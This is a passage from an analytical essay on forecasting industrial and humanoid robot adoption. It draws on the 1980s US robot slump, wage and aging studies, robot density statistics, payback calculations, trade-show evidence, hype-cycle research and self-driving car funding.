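The data supported the forecasts until 1985. In Tani's international comparison, the American stock rose from 6,250 robots in 1982 to 20,000 in 1985, or 47% a year. After that, growth of 20% a year would have reached Hunt and Hunt's minimum of 50,000 by 1990, and 38% would have reached their maximum. Only the forecasts of 150,000 required faster growth than before, about 50% a year. Growth over the next five years averaged about 13% a year, too slow to reach even the minimum, which must have looked very safe in 1985.

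Robot shipments doubled between 1983 and 1985 and then stopped growing. The trade association's figures, as given in the Chicago Fed's *Robots* (1987), show 3,060 robots shipped in 1983, 5,137 in 1984, 6,209 in 1985 and 6,219 in 1986. Anyone who took the early rise as a sign that robots would be widely adopted by 1990 would have been wrong.

Orders may have shown the downturn earlier than shipments, which were still at their peak in 1986. Tech Monitor reported that the association's figure for robot sales fell 15%, from 6,748 in 1985 to 5,713 in 1986. Shipments did not fall that year, so these figures are probably for new orders, which robot makers fill months later.

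### The slump of 1987

The leading American supplier was GMF Robotics, a joint venture between GM and the Japanese robot maker Fanuc. In 1987 its president, Eric Mittelstadt, predicted that the industry's sales would fall 30% that year, from about $600 million to $420 million, and then stay nearly flat for two years. *Tech Monitor* reported that Mittelstadt, who also headed the trade association, told the *Detroit News* that cancelled orders and spending cuts at GM were part of the cause. GMF itself lost $90 million in orders from carmakers, according to the *Los Angeles Times*, half the fall Mittelstadt predicted for the whole industry.

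Carmakers were short of cash and having trouble with the robots they had already bought. GM's chief executive, Roger Smith, had spent billions of dollars on factory automation to cut labor costs and catch up with foreign rivals, according to the Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution*. At GM's new Hamtramck plant in Detroit, robots smashed cars and damaged each other, and the plant was running at half its capacity a year after it opened.

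The Chicago Fed partly blamed the robots' designers. Early American models were often complex and expensive and needed frequent maintenance, while Japanese and European ones were simpler and cheaper. Many people in American robotics instead blamed their customers for being too cautious about adopting robots. The Hamtramck plant is evidence against this as a full explanation, because its owner was not at all cautious.

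### Did American demand collapse?

American robot manufacturers declined in the late 1980s, but many American factories kept buying robots from foreign makers. People often describe the period as a collapse of the American robot market, which is a fair description of what happened to the manufacturers. Their shipments fell from $225.5 million in 1984 to $150.6 million in 1989, according to the U.S. Commerce Department. The industry lost money in four of the five years from 1985 to 1989, and large firms such as Westinghouse left it. Imports rose from $88.4 million in 1984 to $181.4 million in 1989.

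We can estimate what American buyers spent by subtracting exports from American makers' shipments and adding imports. The Commerce Department put imports at 62.7% of the American market in 1989, which implies a market of about $289 million and exports of about $43 million. For 1984, we can use the U.S. International Trade Commission's expectation that 20% of American makers' shipments would be exported in 1983. That gives exports of about $45 million and a market of about $269 million, so spending rose by about 8% from 1984 to 1989.

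Some of that rise may come from double counting, because American firms also resold imported robots. The Commerce Department estimated that correcting for this would put imports' share at 75%, which could put the 1989 market as low as $242 million, 10% less than in 1984. The 1984 figure might need a similar correction. As far as one can tell from these figures, spending was roughly flat.

Comparing 1984 with 1989 leaves out the peak and slump in between. Judging by the number of robots, the slump was probably deep. Adding the shipments of 1986 to Tani's figure for the 1985 stock gives about 26,000 robots in the country at the end of 1986. Four years later there were about 37,000, an increase of under 3,000 a year, though factories may have bought more if they also scrapped old robots. The Commerce Department counted 672 new orders in the third quarter of 1989, which is also a rate of under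 3,000 a year. Orders rose to 1,236 in the same quarter of 1990, with imports filling over 80% of them. Demand was recovering by then, but the forecasts had required strong growth throughout the decade.

### One buyer, the wrong tasks and bad timing

The forecasters expected the market to depend less on carmakers over time. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the car industry had about 40% of American robots at the end of 1982. Hunt and Hunt expected its share to be 25–30% in 1990. Their highest forecast included 34,000 robots loading and unloading machines in other industries, nearly as many as the whole country ended up with for all purposes. Other manufacturers bought far fewer than that, so robot makers still depended on one company's investment plans. If a customer that accounts for 40% of sales halves its purchases, the market shrinks by a fifth even if everyone else buys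 as much as before.

GMF was even more exposed, with about 70% of its business coming from GM in 1984. Over several years, it raised the share of its sales outside the car industry from 10–15% to 40%. Its total sales recovered from a low of $103 million in 1987 to $223 million in 1990.

Robots also took on new tasks later than forecasters expected. About 200 of the 6,200 robots that the Office of Technology Assessment listed for the end of 1982 did assembly work. Hunt and Hunt forecast 9,200 to 23,800 assembly robots by 1990. In *Assembly and machine loading will dominate General Motors robotics programme* (1981), GM's robotics director, Ralph Behler, expected a similar shift toward loading and assembly. In 1987, the Chicago Fed still described carmakers as using robots mainly for painting and welding and less for assembly.

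However, assembly does not explain the whole error. Even without any assembly robots, Hunt and Hunt's forecast would have ranged from 40,800 to 76,200, entirely above the actual number. Robots of the time could also do assembly work, as Japan's many assembly robots showed. According to the Chicago Fed, American researchers put too much effort into sophisticated machines that imitated human workers and too little into finding factory jobs for the robots they already had.

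The remaining error was mostly in timing, and Hunt and Hunt had better evidence on this than they used. To argue that new production technology spreads gradually, they gave yearly counts for two earlier machines. The United States had 7,600 digital computers in 1961 and 56,800 eight years later. It had 8,100 numerically controlled machine tools in 1965 and 26,700 eight years later. If the number of robots had grown from 7,000 in 1982 at the same rate as computers, it would have reached about 52,000 by 1990. At the machine tools' rate, it would have reached about 23,000. A range that wide is of limited use to a planner, and someone else might have chosen different machines for comparison. But the range includes the actual figure of 37,000, which none of the experts' forecasts did.

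## Wages, robot prices and payback time

In Mansfield's model, a machine spreads faster when it earns its buyer a high return and costs little to buy. Most of a robot's return usually comes from the labor it saves, so robots should be most common where workers are scarce or expensive. Economists have mostly found this pattern, both across countries and in individual factories. But wages explain less of the difference in robot use between countries than one might expect. A cheap robot can also be a bad purchase if it works slowly.

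### Aging workforces

In *Demographics and Automation* (2021), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared aging and robot adoption across 60 countries. They reasoned that younger and middle-aged people do most manual production work, so as a population ages, these workers become scarcer, their wages rise, and robots become a better investment. They measured aging as the change from 1990 to 2025 in the ratio of people over 55 to people aged 21 to 55. Because a firm buying a robot that will last 12 years has to consider which workers it can hire over that time, they used United Nations forecasts for the later years. They measured adoption as the growth in industrial robots per thousand industrial workers from 1993 to 2014.

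Aging alone accounted for about 35% of the variation in robot adoption between countries. A rise of 10 percentage points in the ratio was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, while the average country added about 3 over the same period. The ratio rises by 51 points in Germany and 28 in the United States, a difference that could explain about half of Germany's lead in robot adoption.

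This correlation could arise even if aging did not cause robot adoption. For example, robots might reduce the demand for young immigrants, which would make the workforce older. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore repeated the analysis using only the part of aging that could be predicted from birth rates between 1950 and 1985, which robots bought after 1993 cannot have affected. The estimated effect was slightly larger. Aging also did not predict more use of computers or manual machine tools, as it might have if aging countries invested more in all kinds of equipment.

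This is fairly good evidence of a causal effect, though its size is less certain. The estimate shrank by about a quarter when they allowed for each country's existing robots, the size of its manufacturing sector, and changes in education and women's employment. They also left out Japan, because the IFR had changed what it counted as a robot there.

Demographers can forecast population aging decades ahead, and robot sellers cannot inflate the figures. But aging changes slowly, so it is more useful for predicting which countries will have the most robots than for predicting when they will buy them.

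### Which factories buy robots

Germany uses more robots per worker than almost any other country, but few German factories have one. *Robot Adoption at German Plants* (Deng, Plümpe and Stegmaier, 2023) uses a survey of 15,307 plants in all sectors to estimate that 8.2% of manufacturing plants used robots in 2018, up from 5.2% in 2014. Even in the plastics and car industries, about three-quarters of plants had none. The top 5% of robot-using plants owned about half of all robots, while the median user in manufacturing had about two.

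Deng and colleagues also checked which characteristics of a plant in 2014 predicted that it would start using robots by 2018. Size was the most reliable predictor. Among plants of the same size, exporters were more likely to adopt robots, and plants with a larger share of university graduates were less likely. These correlations don't establish why plants bought robots. Large plants may buy them because they can spread the engineering costs over more output, or good managers may both expand their plants and automate them.

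US factories with robots are larger than those without but pay less per worker, according to *Robot Hubs and the Use of Robotics in US Manufacturing Establishments* (Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues, 2025). One likely reason is that production workers make up more of their staff. These workers usually earn less than engineers and managers, and robots can do more of their work. Robots may also have held down pay after they arrived. Either way, a forecaster who expected the best-paying factories to automate first would often be wrong, even if raising wages does lead firms to automate.

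Changes in the minimum wage are a better test of whether wages drive robot adoption, because they are set by governments rather than individual factories. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), by Erik Brynjolfsson and four co-authors, compared American manufacturers on opposite sides of state borders, where the local economy is much the same but minimum wages can differ. A 10% increase in the minimum wage raised robot adoption by roughly 8%. The full data covered about 240,000 single-site firms from 1992 to 2021, according to *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The researchers counted a firm as an adopter once it began importing robots, so they presumably missed firms that bought from American dealers.

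The 8% is relative to the average adoption rate. If 1 firm in 100 would have adopted robots anyway, the higher minimum wage raises that to 1.08 in 100. Lichtenberg also describes studies in Turkey, China and Germany that point in the same direction.

### Robot density

Robot density is the number of industrial robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The IFR published its figures for 2025 in November 2026. The table's figures for additional countries come from two reports of the same data, Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur* and Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026).

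| Country | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, 2025 | Multiple of world average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | 1,066 | 7.0 |
| Singapore | 873 | 5.7 |
| Germany | 469 | 3.1 |
| Japan | 452 | 3.0 |
| Sweden | 392 | 2.6 |
| United States | 323 | 2.1 |
| China | 193 | 1.3 |
| World | 152 | 1.0 |

Wages explain part of this ranking. *Which Nations Really Lead in Industrial Robot Adoption?* (2018), a report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, tried to estimate how much. It calculated how quickly a standard robot system would pay for itself at local wages in 27 countries, and assumed that a country where robots pay for themselves twice as fast should have twice as many per worker. Korea's payback time was 41% of the average, which implies about 207 robots per 10,000 workers, but it had 710 in 2017. Switzerland, where wages are very high,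 had 84% fewer robots than this rule predicted.

ITIF did not estimate this rule from data, so some of the prediction errors may come from the rule itself. But no simple rule based on wages would predict that Korea has more than twice the robot density of Germany, where wages are also high.

Aging helps to explain Korea's lead, because Korea was aging faster than any other country in Acemoglu and Restrepo's sample. Industry mix helps too. The IFR points to Korea's large electronics and car industries, the two biggest buyers of industrial robots. Singapore has few manufacturing employees, so a fairly small number of robots gives it a high density. Robots-Blog's *Robot Race* links those robots mainly to electronics, especially semiconductors. Carmakers accounted for 13,500 of the 38,000 robots installed in the United States in 2025, according to the IFR (2026). However, ITIF notes that Italy,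 Spain and Sweden had fewer robots than it expected from their wages, despite their fairly large car industries.

The density figures are also more reliable for comparing countries within one year's report than for following one country from report to report. The IFR put Korea's density at 1,012 for 2023, 1,220 for 2024 and 1,066 for 2025. Korean factories are unlikely to have increased their robots per worker by a fifth in one year and reduced them by an eighth in the next, so changes in the data probably explain much of the movement. For Singapore, the IFR reported a density of 818 in 2024 after growth of 13% a year since 2019, which implies about 444 in 2019. That is less than half the 918 it published at the time.

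### China and the role of the state

China is the hardest case to explain, partly because its figures changed so much. The IFR's *China overtakes USA in robot density* (2022) gave it 322 robots per 10,000 employees in 2021, fifth in the world. China ranked third in the 2023 data but 22nd in the 2024 data, with a density of 166. The drop came from the IFR's switch to updated employment figures from China's statistics bureau, which evidently include far more factory workers. With about 2 million robots, a density of 166 implies about 120 million factory workers.

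The revision also lowers China's figure for 2020. Interempresas reports that China's robot density rose 147% from 2020 to 2025, which implies a density of about 78 in 2020. The figure published at the time was 246, about three times as high, according to Robotics 24/7's *Robot Density Nearly Doubled Globally in the Past 5 Years*.

Before the revision, ITIF's *Chinese Manufacturers Use 12 Times More Robots Than U.S. Manufacturers* (2023) claimed a twelvefold lead for China after adjusting for wages and attributed it to "not market forces, but government policy." If the 2021 density was too high by the same factor as the 2020 density, the lead falls to about fourfold. That is still large, but it depends on the same assumed payback rule.

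The Chinese government has promoted robots. ITIF cites plans by Guangdong and Anhui provinces to spend about $221 billion on automation and industrial upgrading, but doubts the figures and notes that the Boston Consulting Group reported only around $6 billion in subsidies. SCCEI's *Rise of the Robots in China*, a Stanford University research brief, gives the national target as 150 robots per 10,000 workers by 2020. China easily beat this target according to figures published at the time, but revised figures show that it got about halfway there by 2020 and did not pass 150 until 2024.

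Rising labor costs also encouraged robot adoption. China's stock of industrial robots grew by 38% a year from 2005 to 2016, according to *The Rise of Robots in China* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2019). SCCEI attributes the rise to labor shortages, higher wages and industrial policy. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, gives similar reasons in Xinhua's *China rising as global robotics powerhouse, industry leader says* (2026). Because these causes all grew at once, the national trend alone cannot show how much each contributed. The Chinese minimum-wage study that Lichtenberg describes does suggest that wages mattered. From 2008 to 2012, firms facing a higher minimum wage were more likely to adopt robots, and the effect was stronger among private firms.

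Subsidies make a robot sale in China weaker evidence for a forecaster than the same sale elsewhere. A subsidized buyer may accept a robot that would not otherwise pay for itself, and ITIF thinks some firms may have overstated their robots to collect subsidies. The same caution applies to humanoids wherever governments subsidize them.

### The payback formula

A buyer can estimate how long a robot takes to pay for itself by dividing its price by what it saves each year:

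payback time = price / (yearly labor saved − yearly upkeep)

The labor saved depends on how much the robot does compared with a worker, how many shifts it works, and what a worker costs for a year of one shift. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 to buy and $10,000 a year to maintain, and a worker costs $50,000 per shift-year. At half a worker's output on one shift, it saves $25,000 of labor, or $15,000 after upkeep, and pays for itself in 6.7 years. Other cases work the same way:

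| Robot's output compared with a worker's | Payback on one shift | Payback on two shifts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | never | 10 years |
| 50% | 6.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 80% | 3.3 years | 1.4 years |
| 100% | 2.5 years | 1.1 years |

Adding a second shift more than halves the payback time because upkeep in the example costs the same for one shift as for two. If upkeep doubled with use, the robot with half a worker's output would pay for itself in 3.3 years on two shifts instead of 2.5. The output figure also has to reflect what the robot achieves at the customer's own site, after subtracting the time people spend watching and correcting it.

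Payback time rises more than proportionally as wages fall. If labor cost $10,000 per shift-year instead of $50,000, the robot with 80% of a worker's output would take 16.7 years to pay back on two shifts instead of 1.4, assuming upkeep stayed the same. In practice, upkeep would also cost less, because some of it is labor.

The formula can also understate a robot's value when a firm cannot hire anyone. The robot then lets the firm earn the profit on work that would otherwise go undone, which may be more than a wage. MIT News reports that German firms have used robots more to make up for missing workers, while US firms have more often used them to replace existing workers.

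ITIF's calculation for Korea applies the formula to a conventional system that cost $250,000 and replaced two operators on each of two shifts, with a tenth of the labor kept on to run it. At Korean pay of $45,960 a year, the system saves about $165,000 annually and pays for itself in 18 months, before maintenance costs. ITIF reported 15 months, using an online calculator from the robot supplier RobotWorx that presumably includes other gains.

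### How long buyers will wait

We can convert the minimum returns in Mansfield's study, often 20% a year in Japan and 30% or more in the United States, into payback times. If a robot saves the same amount every year for L years and the buyer requires a yearly return of i, the longest acceptable payback is:

[1 − (1 + i)^(−L)] / i

| Robot's service life | Longest payback at a 20% return | Longest payback at a 30% return |
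| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 2.1 years | 1.8 years |
| 5 years | 3.0 years | 2.4 years |
| 12 years | 4.4 years | 3.2 years |

These figures ignore taxes and resale value. The $100,000 robot with half a worker's output fails every test on one shift. On two shifts, it would pay for itself in 2.5 years. That would satisfy both the Japanese and American requirements if the robot lasted 12 years, but would narrowly miss the American one if it lasted five. A $100,000 robot with 80% of a worker's output on two shifts would be worth buying even if it wore out after three years.

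It is still very uncertain how long humanoids last, because most are probably less than two years old and few have been observed working for five. A buyer can still assume a service life and solve the formula for the most a humanoid is worth. Suppose it lasts five years, costs $10,000 a year to maintain, and must earn a 30% annual return. If it produces half a worker's output on one shift, the buyer should spend at most about $37,000 on the robot and its setup. If a person also has to spend a tenth of each shift supervising it, the limit falls to about $24,000. If it produces 80% of a worker's output on each of two shifts without supervision, the limit rises to about $170,000. A $50,000 humanoid would be too expensive in the first two cases but priced well below the limit in the third.

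### Would cheaper robots be enough?

Lower prices would help humanoids spread, but probably not enough by themselves. In the one-shift example, halving the price of a robot with half a worker's output cuts the payback time from 6.7 years to 3.3. Raising its output to 80% of a worker's at the original price has the same effect. If the robot manages only a fifth of a worker's output on one shift, the labor it saves just covers its upkeep, so it would save no money even if it were free.

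The minimum-wage results give a rough idea of how strongly firms respond to costs. If firms respond to cheaper robots as they do to more expensive labor, halving the price of robots would raise the chance of adoption by about 75%. Where 1 firm in 100 would have adopted robots at the old price, fewer than 2 would at the new one. The real response could be larger, because a minimum wage raises pay for only some of a firm's workers and because halving the price is a far larger change than wages usually undergo.

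The robot itself is only a small part of the cost of a conventional robot system. Acemoglu and Restrepo's trade figures imply a price of about $66,000 for an industrial robot, about a quarter of the $250,000 that ITIF assumed for a complete system. At those prices, halving the price of the robot would make the whole system only about 13% cheaper. The robot's share is approximate because the two prices come from different sources and years, but the Michigan panel's estimate in the 1980s was similar, at 30%.

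If a customer's own staff could set up a general-purpose robot, the machine would account for most of the cost, and price cuts would matter much more than they did for earlier robots. But if each new task still took weeks of engineering, a humanoid with a low list price could cost several times that price by the time it did useful work.

Smaller factories would probably gain the most from easier setup. ITIF's figures imply an average payback time of about three years across its 27 countries, and less where wages are high. That average is unlikely to hold for every factory, because more than 90% of German manufacturing plants had no robots in 2018. Those plants employed about 70% of the country's manufacturing workers. Many of the plants probably make too little of any one product to justify the engineering needed to set up a robot, even if the arm itself were cheaper.

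## Trade shows and publicity

Trade shows give forecasters something to count well before there is much data on a new kind of robot's output, upkeep and service life, which buyers need to work out a payback time. The number of exhibitors measures how many companies hope to sell robots, and attendance measures how many people want to see them. Neither measures orders, and a robot on a stand may be years away from working for a customer.

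Exhibitor numbers can stay high even when sales are weak. In June 2001, more than 175 robotics companies exhibited at the American industry's biennial show near Chicago. *Robotics-makers Reach Out* (Meredith, 2001) reported that many of their orders were on hold because people were buying fewer cars, and that the companies were trying to win customers in other industries.

### Detroit, March 1982

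Robots VI, which Hunt and Hunt call Robotics VI, was the show that had raised hopes for American robots in 1982. More than 2,000 people toured the stands in Detroit's Cobo Hall on the first full day, according to *'U' prof leader in robotics* (Adam, 1982), a report in the University of Michigan's student newspaper. Full admission cost about $400, so few of them can have come out of idle curiosity. A union official said some sessions drew 600 or 700 people, up from 100 the year before. *Bursting at the seams at Robot VI* (1982), a report in the journal *Industrial Robot*, described an almost insatiable American appetite for robots.

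Hunt and Hunt write that attendance passed even the most optimistic projections. They also name United Technologies, Westinghouse and Bendix among the large firms that had announced plans to make robots. Yet on March 19 the metalworking journal *Iron Age* described an industry that had become popular but was short of orders. Robot makers told Hunt and Hunt they were dismayed that the public had discovered robots just as sales were lagging. The publicity probably misled outsiders more than it misled the people selling the machines.

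Whether the show was a false alarm depends on the forecast period. The crowds were not a sign of strong orders that spring. Growth in shipments up to 1985 would have seemed to confirm a forecast based on them, but they were no guide to 1990. Many visitors may still have wanted robots, since Hunt and Hunt thought the long recession had caused some customers to cancel or delay their orders.

### More exhibitors, counted in different ways

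The World Robot Conference, an annual exhibition in Beijing, has grown quickly in recent years:

| Year | Exhibiting companies | Exhibits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | about 160 | nearly 600 |
| 2024 | 169 | over 600 |
| 2025 | over 200 | over 1,500 |
| 2026 | over 300, or 373 | over 2,000, or over 3,000 |

The 2023 figures come from Xinhua's *China's robot industry spurs world economic recovery* (2023). The lower figures for 2026 come from Global Times' *World Robot Conference opens in Beijing on Wednesday, showcasing real-world uses* (2026), which reports 36% growth in exhibitors. People's Daily Online's *2026 World Robot Conference opens in Beijing, 311 new products unveiled* (2026) gives the count of 373 companies. There were about 274 exhibitors in 2025 if the number grew 36% to 373, or about 220 if it grew 36% to 300.

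Humanoids are harder to track from year to year. The Beijing Municipal Government reported a record 27 humanoid robots at the 2024 show (*27 Humanoid Robots Made Their Debut Appearance at 2024 World Robot Conference*, 2024) and a year later announced a record 50 humanoid companies (*World Robot Conference 2025*, 2025). These figures do not show that humanoids nearly doubled, because the first counts robots and the second counts companies.

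Public interest grew faster than the number of sellers. The Beijing Municipal Government's *2026 World Robot Conference Concludes* (2026) reports 557,000 visits, up 106%, which implies about 270,000 the year before. Unlike the visitors in Detroit, many of these people came on days open to the general public, and probably few of them were buying equipment for a factory.

CES, the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas, listed 38 exhibitors of humanoid robots in January 2026, 21 of them Chinese, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Chinese Innovation Shines at CES 2026* (2026). The trade site CNMRA (2026) says the true number may be higher, and counts 598 robotics exhibitors of all kinds. The show had more than 4,100 exhibitors, so about 15% were in robotics and under 1% in humanoids. Its attendance of 148,000 doesn't measure interest in robots, because most exhibitors were selling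 something else.

### Autonomous, scripted or steered by hand

A demonstration can be more informative than a head count, if the visitor knows how the robot is controlled. In its report on the 2026 Beijing show, KrASIA (2026) passes on three checks suggested by a company that sells AI models for robots:

- Look for staff with a remote controller or a computer behind the stand.
- See whether the robot only moves between fixed points or repeats an identical task.
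- Move an object unexpectedly, and see whether the robot replans or reaches for the old position.

Most of the robots in Detroit would have failed the last two tests. In *The Robotics Revolution*, Roberts (1982) describes seeing hundreds of them there, almost all following a stored sequence of steps. They carried on even if the parts stopped coming or the gripper missed one. One exception used a camera to pick certain marker pens out of a pile. It needed 20 seconds of computing time, and a Caterpillar engineer told Adam's paper that he was not very impressed.

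Scripted robots can still be worth buying, as welding robots in car plants have been. A scripted demonstration is weak evidence only when the robot is meant to be general-purpose, because it cannot show that the robot would cope with a different task.

Remote control is a more serious problem for a forecaster. At CES in 2026, Boston Dynamics' humanoid, Atlas, got up from the floor, walked fluidly around a stage and waved while an engineer steered it from nearby (WBUR, 2026). The company said Atlas would move on its own in real use. The machine on stage was a prototype, and the commercial version was not yet working, according to BGR's *Hyundai Revealed Boston Dynamics' Next-Gen Humanoid Robots*. TechRadar's *CES 2026 robots were wild, silly, and sometimes disappointing* suggests that people may have been steering many of the other humanoids too.

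Household robots at CES were slow and unreliable. LG's robot loaded one piece of clothing into a washing machine "almost painfully slowly", according to The Star's *Humanoid robots pour coffee, fold laundry at CES. Painfully slowly* (2026). On the first day, a Gizmodo reporter found that SwitchBot's household robot could only spin back and forth, though it later put a shirt in a washing machine.

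By August, the robots in Beijing were visibly faster than at earlier shows there, according to KrASIA. Exhibitors credited engineering improvements more than any breakthrough in the AI models. Galaxea AI showed a robot that could open a plastic bag and pack groceries into it, which is difficult because the bag keeps changing shape. The robot took about two and a half minutes per bag and sometimes needed help from staff. Galaxea's staff said the whole system could process about 100 orders in eight hours, or one every 4.8 minutes. At one bag per order, bagging would take more than half of that time.

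Another exhibitor covered a wall with more than 30 screens showing live video of robots at work in different cities, including one at a road junction and one in a car dealership. People's Daily Online's *From the stage to the shop floor* (2026) contrasts this with the usual dancing robots. The live feeds are better evidence of deployment than a dance, but they do not show who is paying for the robots or how often a person has to step in.

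### Promises from earlier shows

Few promises companies make at trade shows are specific enough and old enough to check. Around the time of the 2024 Beijing show, the Chinese company AgiBot planned to deploy 300 robots by mid-October, according to Circuit Digest's *Advanced Humanoid Robots Debuts at Beijing's World Robot Conference 2024*. In January 2026, AGIBOT (2026) announced that it had shipped a total of 5,000. That is almost 17 times the number planned, but it does not show whether the company met its deadline or how many of the robots were doing useful work.

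In August 2024, the investor Wei Cao of Lanchi Ventures said that a commercially feasible use for humanoids in manufacturing could come within a year or two, according to TechBullion's *Tesla's Optimus Faces Fierce Competition At Beijing Robot Conference*. In 2026, ChinaTechNews' *China robot makers flock to Beijing show, seek path to mass adoption* found robots of various kinds on some Chinese assembly lines but little large-scale adoption beyond pilots. Fu Qiang, a partner at the robot maker Galbot, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr, in a report translated by KrASIA, that some uses are now deliverable but not yet at scale. Cao's forecast may have been right, since he predicted only a feasible use, and common use requires much more.

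Home robots have made less progress. At the 2024 show, UniX AI presented a two-armed robot, Wanda, as able to do household jobs from laundry to dishwashing. In 2026, KrASIA found that nearly every household robot on display was still a demonstration, and tasks often took 10 to 15 minutes. People in the industry thought the technology might need another two to five years to begin meeting public expectations. These cases are too few to give a success rate, but they suggest that companies find it easier to build the robots they promise than to make them useful.

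Some of the boldest promises are not yet due. At CES in 2026, Boston Dynamics (2026) said it would deploy Atlas that year at Hyundai, its majority owner, and at Google DeepMind, with other customers to follow in 2027. Hyundai plans to make 30,000 humanoid robots a year by 2028, according to Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026), and to start using them to sort parts at its Georgia car factory that year. Work at that factory would be much better evidence of deployment than the 2026 deliveries, because Google DeepMind is a research laboratory and Hyundai could use its first robots only for tests, so Boston Dynamics could keep its 2026 promise without any robot doing productive work.

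### The hype cycle

In the Bloomberg article that The Star republished, Bill Ray, chief of research at the market research firm Gartner, said that humanoids "look great walking on stage, but are entirely impractical in use." Gartner also created the hype cycle, the best-known account of how publicity relates to adoption. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) lists its five stages as a technology trigger, a peak of inflated expectations, a trough of disillusionment, a slope of enlightenment and a plateau of productivity. If robots followed this pattern, a forecaster could treat record crowds as a sign of the peak and expect a slump followed by wide use.

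The hype cycle combines a hump-shaped curve of excitement with the S-curve of a maturing technology. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) notes that researchers have described only in outline how the two interact. So even someone who accepts the cycle cannot use the height of the peak to calculate how many years will pass before the plateau.

Researchers who have tested Gartner's hype cycle have mostly been critical. *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010) examined 46 energy technologies that Gartner had placed on the curve between 2003 and 2009. It compared three of them, including tidal and solar power, with counts of news articles and internet searches. The paper strongly criticized Gartner's method and recommended basing it on a mathematical model. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own data and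 found inconsistencies.

The investor Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of Gartner's charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016). According to a summary by TechRecipe, only a few of the more than 200 technologies developed as predicted, and more than 50 appeared on the chart just once. Podcasts were among these, so a technology can drop off the chart and still succeed.

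The Economist's *Free exchange* extended Mullany's work and estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten never recover. If the other four in ten all reach wide use, then only about half of technologies enter the trough (0.2/0.4 = 0.5).

However, *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* cites a 2020 study by Kaivo-Oja in which most of 151 technologies followed the general structure of the hype cycle. The studies may disagree because they differ in how closely a technology has to match the curve. The Economist's estimate is more useful for forecasting because it includes technologies that boomed, collapsed and never recovered.

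American factory robots fit the hype cycle fairly well, with a boom in the early 1980s, a slump in 1987 and record orders in 2005. But we know this only because orders recovered. Gerard, a critic of the hype cycle, notes that advocates of failed technologies like it because it implies that success is inevitable. If publicity for humanoids collapsed, they would have about a 40% chance of recovering based on The Economist's figures, before considering anything specific to robots.

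### What attention can signal

Trade shows are better evidence about supply than about demand. Large firms were interested in robots in 1982, and IBM launched new robot systems at the Detroit show. But American robot makers lost money later in the decade, so a crowded show can be an early sign of competition but not of profits.

Parts suppliers may be worth watching more closely than robot makers. One of the four halls in Beijing in 2026 was for component suppliers, and the chipmakers AMD, Infineon and Realtek came looking for business. At CES, Chinese companies showed sensors, computing hardware and actuators (the motors that move a robot's joints), according to Gasgoo's *The tech extravaganza becomes home turf* (2026). More suppliers should make robots cheaper and shortages less likely. However, robot makers can buy parts with investors' money, so strong demand for components does not prove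 that anyone is using the finished robots.

Evidence about buyers is rarer. At the Beijing conference, 49 state-owned companies brought 12 engineering problems from fields such as power grids and mining, and the program included a day for procurement. Companies with a specific problem are much closer to placing an order than the average visitor, though state-owned ones may also attend because the government wants them to. The conference also launched a plan to choose 1,000 uses a year for free robot trials, which could put many more robots on customers' sites without any sales.

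## Venture funding and stock-market listings

Free trials cost robot makers money, which most humanoid companies have to raise from investors because they don't yet earn enough from sales. Much of this money is venture capital, which investors provide to young companies in exchange for shares. Each funding round sets a price per share, and the company's valuation is that price multiplied by the number of shares.

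Funding reflects what investors expect and how much companies can spend on development. It could predict adoption because investors, who can see trial results and talk to customers before they invest, may know more than the public. The money may also speed up adoption by paying for engineers, training data and factories. If investors are well informed, the robots that spread should usually come from the best-funded companies. If funding speeds up development, the technology should improve after a boom even when most of the funded companies fail.

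A high valuation does not mean that investors think success is likely. Suppose a company has a probability p of being worth X in T years, and will otherwise be worth nothing. An investor who could earn a yearly return of i elsewhere should value it today at:

V = pX / (1 + i)^T

In September 2025, investors valued the American humanoid robot maker Figure at $39 billion, according to State of AI's *why we were wrong about humanoids*. If investors require a 10% annual return, about a 10% chance that Figure will be worth $1 trillion in ten years is enough to justify that price, ignoring any new shares it issues, so they could pay it even if they expected Figure to fail.

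### Self-driving cars

Enough time has passed to judge the investment boom in self-driving cars. Researchers at the Brookings Institution counted about $80 billion in related investments and acquisitions between August 2014 and June 2017. Companies also predicted when the cars would be in use. In August 2016, Ford said it would have fully driverless cars in a ride service by 2021. A month later, John Zimmer, co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. GM said in 2017 that it would run driverless taxis on a large scale in 2019.

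Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. But Ford never launched its planned service, and Argo AI, the company it had funded to develop the technology, closed in 2022. GM gave up on driverless taxis in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion.

Zimmer's forecast is the most useful for measuring the delay because it was about wide use. Lyft provided about 830 million rides in 2024, so most of them would be at least 415 million a year. In February 2026, Waymo reported over 400,000 rides a week, or about 21 million a year, which is roughly a twentieth of 415 million. Waymo will pass 415 million rides a year in late 2028 if its rides triple every year, as they did in 2025, or in 2030 if they only double. Driverless cars would then reach the scale Zimmer expected, seven to nine years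 later than he forecast.

Yearly funding for self-driving vehicles was a poor guide to when robotaxi services would grow. *State of Robotics 2026* (2026), a report by the venture capital firm F-Prime, shows private funding falling from $9.7 billion in 2021 to $2.2 billion in 2023. Waymo was providing about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023, and that number grew about fortyfold in the three years after funding slumped. In early 2026, when it was already clear that the cars worked, investors put $16 billion into Waymo at a valuation of $126 billion, up from $45 billion in 2024.

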